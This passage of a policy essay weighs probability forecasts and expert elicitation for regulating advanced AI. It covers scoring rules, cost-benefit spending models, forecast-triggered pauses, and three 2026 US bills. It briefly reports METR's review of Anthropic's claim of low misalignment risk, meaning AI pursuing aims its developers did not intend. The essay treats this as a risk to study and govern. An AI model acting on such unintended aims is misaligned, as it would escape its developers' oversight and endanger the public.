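That leaves the forecaster's track record, which may not reveal even large errors about rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. If the events' probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, showing that the other forecaster is better would take about a hundred million forecasts with a logarithmic score and about a trillion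 with the Brier score.

Those numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, luck would affect both almost equally, and distinguishing them with the logarithmic score would take somewhat over 100,000 questions. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, between one and two thousand would be enough. Software flaws could supply that many questions if forecasters estimated the chance that criminals will exploit each flaw this month. Such questions can therefore reveal whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks in general, but a good record on software flaws would be little evidence of accuracy about extinction.

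Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the scoring rules push estimates up. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who says 0% and is wrong gets an infinite penalty, so it is safer to estimate high. If a forecaster thinks a risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%, the best answer is the average, about 0.5%, which is much closer to the higher figure. But that average doesn't exaggerate the risk, because a government comparing costs with expected deaths should use it too.

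### Smaller and nearer harms

The argument is strong against precise probabilities of extinction but weaker against estimates of how a policy would affect more ordinary harms, as DNA screening shows.

| | Human extinction from AI | AI-assisted epidemic | Sales of dangerous DNA after a screening law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases | None | Natural epidemics, but no AI-assisted attack on this scale | Test orders under voluntary screening |
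| Theory | None that covers loss of control | Good models of how diseases spread, but not of who attacks | Inspectors can examine how sellers check orders |
| Time needed to score forecasts | Nobody could score a forecast of extinction that came true | Many decades | About a year |

None of the three objections rules out estimates like those in the last column. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, and accept using forecasts for lower-stakes policies. But a government wants to know how much a law would reduce the risk of an epidemic. A law that cuts dangerous sales by 80% might cut that risk by much less, because attackers could buy abroad or get the pathogen another way. An estimate of the reduction can rest partly on measurements, but how attackers would respond remains a judgement.

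Choosing an outcome that is easy to check can also make a forecast useless. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a Metaculus question on which forecasters gave a 96% chance that machines will match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure, but only because the question defined intelligence as performance on graduate exams. A forecast of how many DNA orders will be screened could likewise be accurate but uninformative about epidemics.

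One reader of the essay raised a problem specific to policy effects. If we would certainly deflect a large asteroid, the chance of one killing everyone is close to zero, but that doesn't mean we can stop preparing. The sensible comparison is with a world where nobody tries to deflect it. The reader saw no such world for AI, because companies make their systems controllable simply to sell them, and concluded that probabilities are useless here. That conclusion goes too far, because a government can compare a particular law with the rules and company practices that would exist without it. It doesn't need to know the risk in a world without any safety work.

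Another reader pointed out that uncertainty weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk). That is a forecast of how a policy would affect existential risk, which they say nobody can forecast. They defend their position by placing the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others' freedom. This is a reasonable way to decide who has to make the case, but it doesn't show whether a restriction would make people safer.

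### Decisions made without numbers

A government that refuses to use probabilities still makes implicit assumptions about them. In the earlier example, a screening law that cost $100 million a year was worth passing if it lowered the annual risk of an epidemic by at least 0.02 percentage points. A government that rejects the law based only on those costs and benefits is acting as if the reduction would be smaller. Its ministers may never have thought about how large the reduction would be, and writing down their implicit assumption would let others challenge it.

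This argument is sound, but it doesn't show that experts can supply a better number. It also gives only an upper limit, since the rejection is consistent with a reduction of 0.019 points or with no reduction at all.

Numbers also expose disagreements that words such as "likely" hide, but people can misread numbers too. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about technology because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. They would call someone an optimist if their estimate were about a thousandth of that. A panel can reduce this confusion by giving expected deaths and familiar comparisons along with the percentage.

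### The dispute over funding

Accurate numbers are worth paying for only if they change what somebody does. In 2026, a former top-ranked forecaster on the prediction platform Manifold argued in *forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* that forecasts mostly don't. According to the post, effective altruists (people who try to find the most effective ways of doing good) have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. Supporters of other causes can point to hens freed from cages or to about 200,000 lives saved by a malaria charity. The forecaster sees no comparable examples of decisions that forecasting has clearly improved, and likens it to blockchain, a tool whose supporters look for problems it might solve.

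Josh Rosenberg, the Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive, defended the field in *comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*. He disclosed his role at the start, since the institute depends on funding for forecasting. He says its work has informed AI companies' safety policies and US national security officials, but that most of the details are confidential. In one public example, a tournament run by the institute partly inspired a grant programme for better AI benchmarks. Rosenberg concedes that fitting conditional policy forecasts to decision makers' needs is still a big challenge.

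The critic replied that people whose jobs depend on forecasting should assume they overrate it. The advice is fair, but it is a reason to check Rosenberg's evidence, not to dismiss it, and outsiders can't check the confidential part. A participant from the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of research results, took a middle position, saying that organisations that spend enormous sums are interested in forecasts but most will do nothing substantial with them. The participant knew of no randomised trial of the benefits.

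Such a trial should measure how often forecasts change officials' choices, because a rough calculation shows that the value of an elicitation depends on this. Suppose a $1 million elicitation informs a $50 million programme and has a 5% chance of leading the funder to switch to a programme that does 50% more good. The expected gain is worth 5% × 50% × $50 million, or $1.25 million. If the chance of a switch is 1%, the gain is only $250,000 and the elicitation isn't worth its cost. Researchers could ask officials to record their choice before and after they see the forecasts, which would show how often they switch, though not whether the new choice is better.

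### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Some economists take a risk estimate as given and ask how much it is worth paying to lower it. US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. By that standard, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's average annual income. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Charles Jones, 2025) builds on this reasoning with a model that gives no weight to future generations, so it avoids the objection that a nearly infinite number of possible descendants could justify any sacrifice. *Longtermism's Limited Role* (Shulman and Thornley) also finds that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more government spending against catastrophes.

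In Jones's model, the risk of extinction after spending x is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

where δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that money could ever remove, and α is how quickly spending removes that share. Jones sets α by asking how much of the removable risk would disappear if a country spent its entire GDP on safety for one year. His main case has a 1% risk over ten years. Half of it is removable, and a year's GDP would remove half of that.

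| Assumption | Best spending each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% of GDP | 0.67% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| 80% of the risk is removable | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |

Under the same equations, the best amount to spend falls to zero if only about 12% of the risk is removable, or if spending a year's GDP would remove less than about 15% of the removable part. When Jones ran the model ten million times with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of the runs. That fraction depends on the ranges he chose in the absence of data, such as 0% to 100% for the removable share of the risk, so it isn't the probability that spending is pointless.

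The calculation depends only on the product of the risk and the share of it that can be removed. A 1% risk that is half removable therefore justifies the same spending as a 5% risk that is one-tenth removable. Surveys that cover only the likelihood of a catastrophe don't measure the quantity that matters, which is the largest absolute reduction in risk that money can buy.

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, argues in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?”* that most proposals for making AI safer also affect how AI develops, so a government can't simply increase safety spending as a separate item. He puts total investment in AI at about 1% of US GDP, a small fraction of the 15.8% in Jones's main case. Jones's model also treats safety spending as a single category, so its results can suggest that a government is spending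 too little but can't help it choose between audits and DNA screening.

### Forecasts that trigger regulation

Abaluck wants forecasts to determine when a regulator steps in. Under the proposal, several AI systems would have read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading AI company. They would continually estimate the chance of disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months if each company carried on as planned. If the estimate for a company crossed a set level, it would have to pause development while people audited it. The company could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen and stayed lower for a fixed period.

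Abaluck prefers this to commitments that take effect when an AI shows a dangerous ability, because tests may miss the ability or detect it too late. The condition "if the company carries on as planned" also matters, because without it, forecasters who expected the regulator to step in would lower their estimates, and the regulator might then see no reason to step in.

But the proposal doesn't settle its most important number, the level of risk that should trigger action. Abaluck says a 10% chance of extinction within a year would require immediate action, and leaves lower thresholds to later research. The regulator also needs a rule for combining several risks, and Abaluck suggests using the highest. Suppose the threshold is 1%, and there are five separate risks of 0.6% each, with forecasting errors that have a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. At least one forecast will then exceed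 1% about 38% of the time, although none of the risks does. Yet the chance that at least one of the five disasters happens is about 3%, far above the highest single figure.

Forecasts of disaster become harder to check the more effectively they guide policy. A high forecast leads to a pause, so nobody learns whether the disaster would have happened, and only the low forecasts get tested.

Abaluck concedes that a forecast of danger doesn't identify the remedy, yet the proposal defaults to a pause. Suppose the risk is 2% if a company continues. If the danger comes from that company's own model, a pause might cut the risk to 0.5%. If rivals abroad are only a month behind, it might cut the risk to 1.9%. The forecast triggers a pause in both cases, though the pause reduces risk fifteen times as much in the first. The forecast could instead trigger an investigation, in which experts estimate how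 much a pause, stronger security or tighter access would each reduce the risk.

### Choosing without a single probability

A government that distrusts any one estimate can use robust decision-making, which looks for a policy that works reasonably well across a range of estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible. The table shows hypothetical net benefits, in billions of dollars, compared with passing no law.

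| | If the risk is low | If the risk is high |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory incident reporting | +0.1 | +2 |
| Licensing of AI models | −3 | +40 |

Two rules meant to deal with uncertainty lead to opposite choices here. Under Narayanan and Kapoor's rule, the government should choose incident reporting, since licensing does harm if the risk is low. Lashkari raises the possibility of judging every option by the most pessimistic probability in the plausible range. That rule favours licensing, because high risk is the worst case whatever the government does.

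With these numbers, licensing has the larger expected benefit if the chance of the high risk is above about 7.5%. A government can use either rule without saying whether it thinks the chance is higher or lower than that, but it will still bear the consequences. Robust decision-making replaces the estimate of the risk, but someone still has to estimate the policies' four benefits. It works best when one policy has the larger benefit in both columns.

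Committing to a policy in stages reduces the need to settle everything at once. A government might require incident reports now, prepare a licensing office, and start licensing only if a trial finds that an AI model greatly helps novices in a laboratory. Experts would then be judging a measurable result. The warning could still come too late, as Abaluck worries, and an AI passed the virology test years before most forecasters expected. If a licensing office takes 18 months to set up, the trigger has to come at least 18 months before the danger.

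Reviewers can also assess a risk in a written argument. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend). METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. If a panel had reported only a 0.1% risk, readers would not have learned this reason. If limited ability keeps the risk low, the estimate may not hold for the next, more capable model, and the review gives little reason to think the existing safeguards would be enough.

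Readers of a written review may disagree about what "low" means. To make this clearer, reviewers could add one probability for the current model and another for a more capable model with the same safeguards. The difference would show how much their judgment relies on the current model's limited capabilities, and others could check their reasoning in the written argument.

### Three bills before Congress

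According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), in early December 2026 the US Congress had three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
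|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main difference from the others | No binding federal safety standards | A model needs approval before release | Government safety standards, liability for developers, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| Stage | Revised bill | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |

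Hashim and colleagues call SAFE the strongest of the three bills, but they are judging what it would require, not how much it would lower the risk of a catastrophe. No elicitation comparing the three appears to have been published, which is unsurprising because Targeted News Service carried the announcement of MONITOR only on 3 December. The panel studies described earlier can't provide that comparison because none asked about these packages of rules.

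An elicitation would first have to specify the text that experts are judging. FRONTIER has changed since July, when it would have overridden some state laws, according to BillTrack50. SAFE's sponsors published an outline in November and were still asking for comments on the wording, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

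The experts would also need to know what would happen if no bill passed. Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. An expert who assumes that this practice will continue anyway could therefore expect MONITOR to change little, while one who assumes that the next president will end the practice could expect a large effect. Asking experts to estimate the effect in both cases would separate their views of the bill from their predictions about politics.

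The definition of a catastrophe matters as much. PolicyRisk's summary of the July version of FRONTIER gives the threshold as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage. A panel using this threshold would mostly estimate a bill's effect on fairly small disasters. A bill that prevents many of those might do little to prevent an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, so the panel should estimate its effects on small and large disasters separately.

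The ranking could change with the period covered. Most of SAFE's measures would take 18 months to start, although the government would get emergency powers to halt models almost at once. Leaving those powers aside, if SAFE became law on 1 March 2027, it might halve a constant risk once the delayed measures were in force. A hypothetical weaker law that cut the same risk by 20% from the first day would then reduce risk more over a short period, while SAFE would reduce it more over a long one.

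| Period | Reduction from SAFE | Reduction from the weaker law |
|---|---|---|
| To the end of 2028 | 9% | 20% |
| To the end of 2032 | 37% | 20% |

Experts also have to judge which models a law would cover. The July version of FRONTIER defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). As training methods improve, companies can build equally capable models with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold may miss some dangerous ones.

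Finally, a power to block models reduces risk only if officials use it. If evaluators would recognise 60% of dangerous models and the Commerce Secretary would block half of those, the law would stop 30% of all dangerous models. Researchers could ask about recognition and blocking separately, and could ask people who have worked in regulation about blocking. Separate estimates would also help compare government evaluators with independent ones, which might differ in how much they find and in how readily officials act on their reports.

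Legislators usually change the bills they choose between. They might, for example, combine MONITOR's approval rule with SAFE's evaluators. Five optional provisions make 32 possible laws, too many for a panel to assess one by one. The panel could instead estimate the effect of each provision alone, then of each whole bill and the few combinations that seem most likely to pass.

### Who sits on the panel

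The people who know most about these bills often have a stake in them. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the Senate for binding safety standards and compulsory independent audits. The signatories included the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and FAR.AI, all organisations where a researcher would naturally look for panellists. AI companies have a stake too. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which Hashim (2026) describes as much weaker than FRONTIER. Independent evaluators could gain business from FRONTIER or MONITOR, while SAFE would give more of the testing to the government.

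People with a stake in a policy aren't necessarily wrong about it. Someone may work for a safety group because they had already concluded that audits would prevent disasters. Excluding everyone with a stake would remove most of the people who know how companies test their models. But the panel's makeup can determine the result. Suppose that, on average, safety advocates expect a bill to cut the risk by 40%, company employees by 10% and academics by 20%. A panel of ten advocates, six employees and four academics gives an average of 27%. If the panel instead has five advocates, eleven employees and four academics with the same average views, the average falls to 19.5%.

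Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar bias in who becomes an AI researcher or a forecaster. They would put more weight on forecasting specialists than on AI experts. However, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on questions that have since been answered, so a government has no neutral group whose estimates it can simply adopt.

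A researcher can instead set the number of places for each group before inviting anyone, then publish each group's estimates separately, along with its members' employers and public positions on the bills. Agreement between groups with opposing interests would be more convincing than a high average. If company employees also thought that requiring approval before release would reduce the risk most, Congress would have more reason to believe it than if only the groups campaigning for binding rules thought so.
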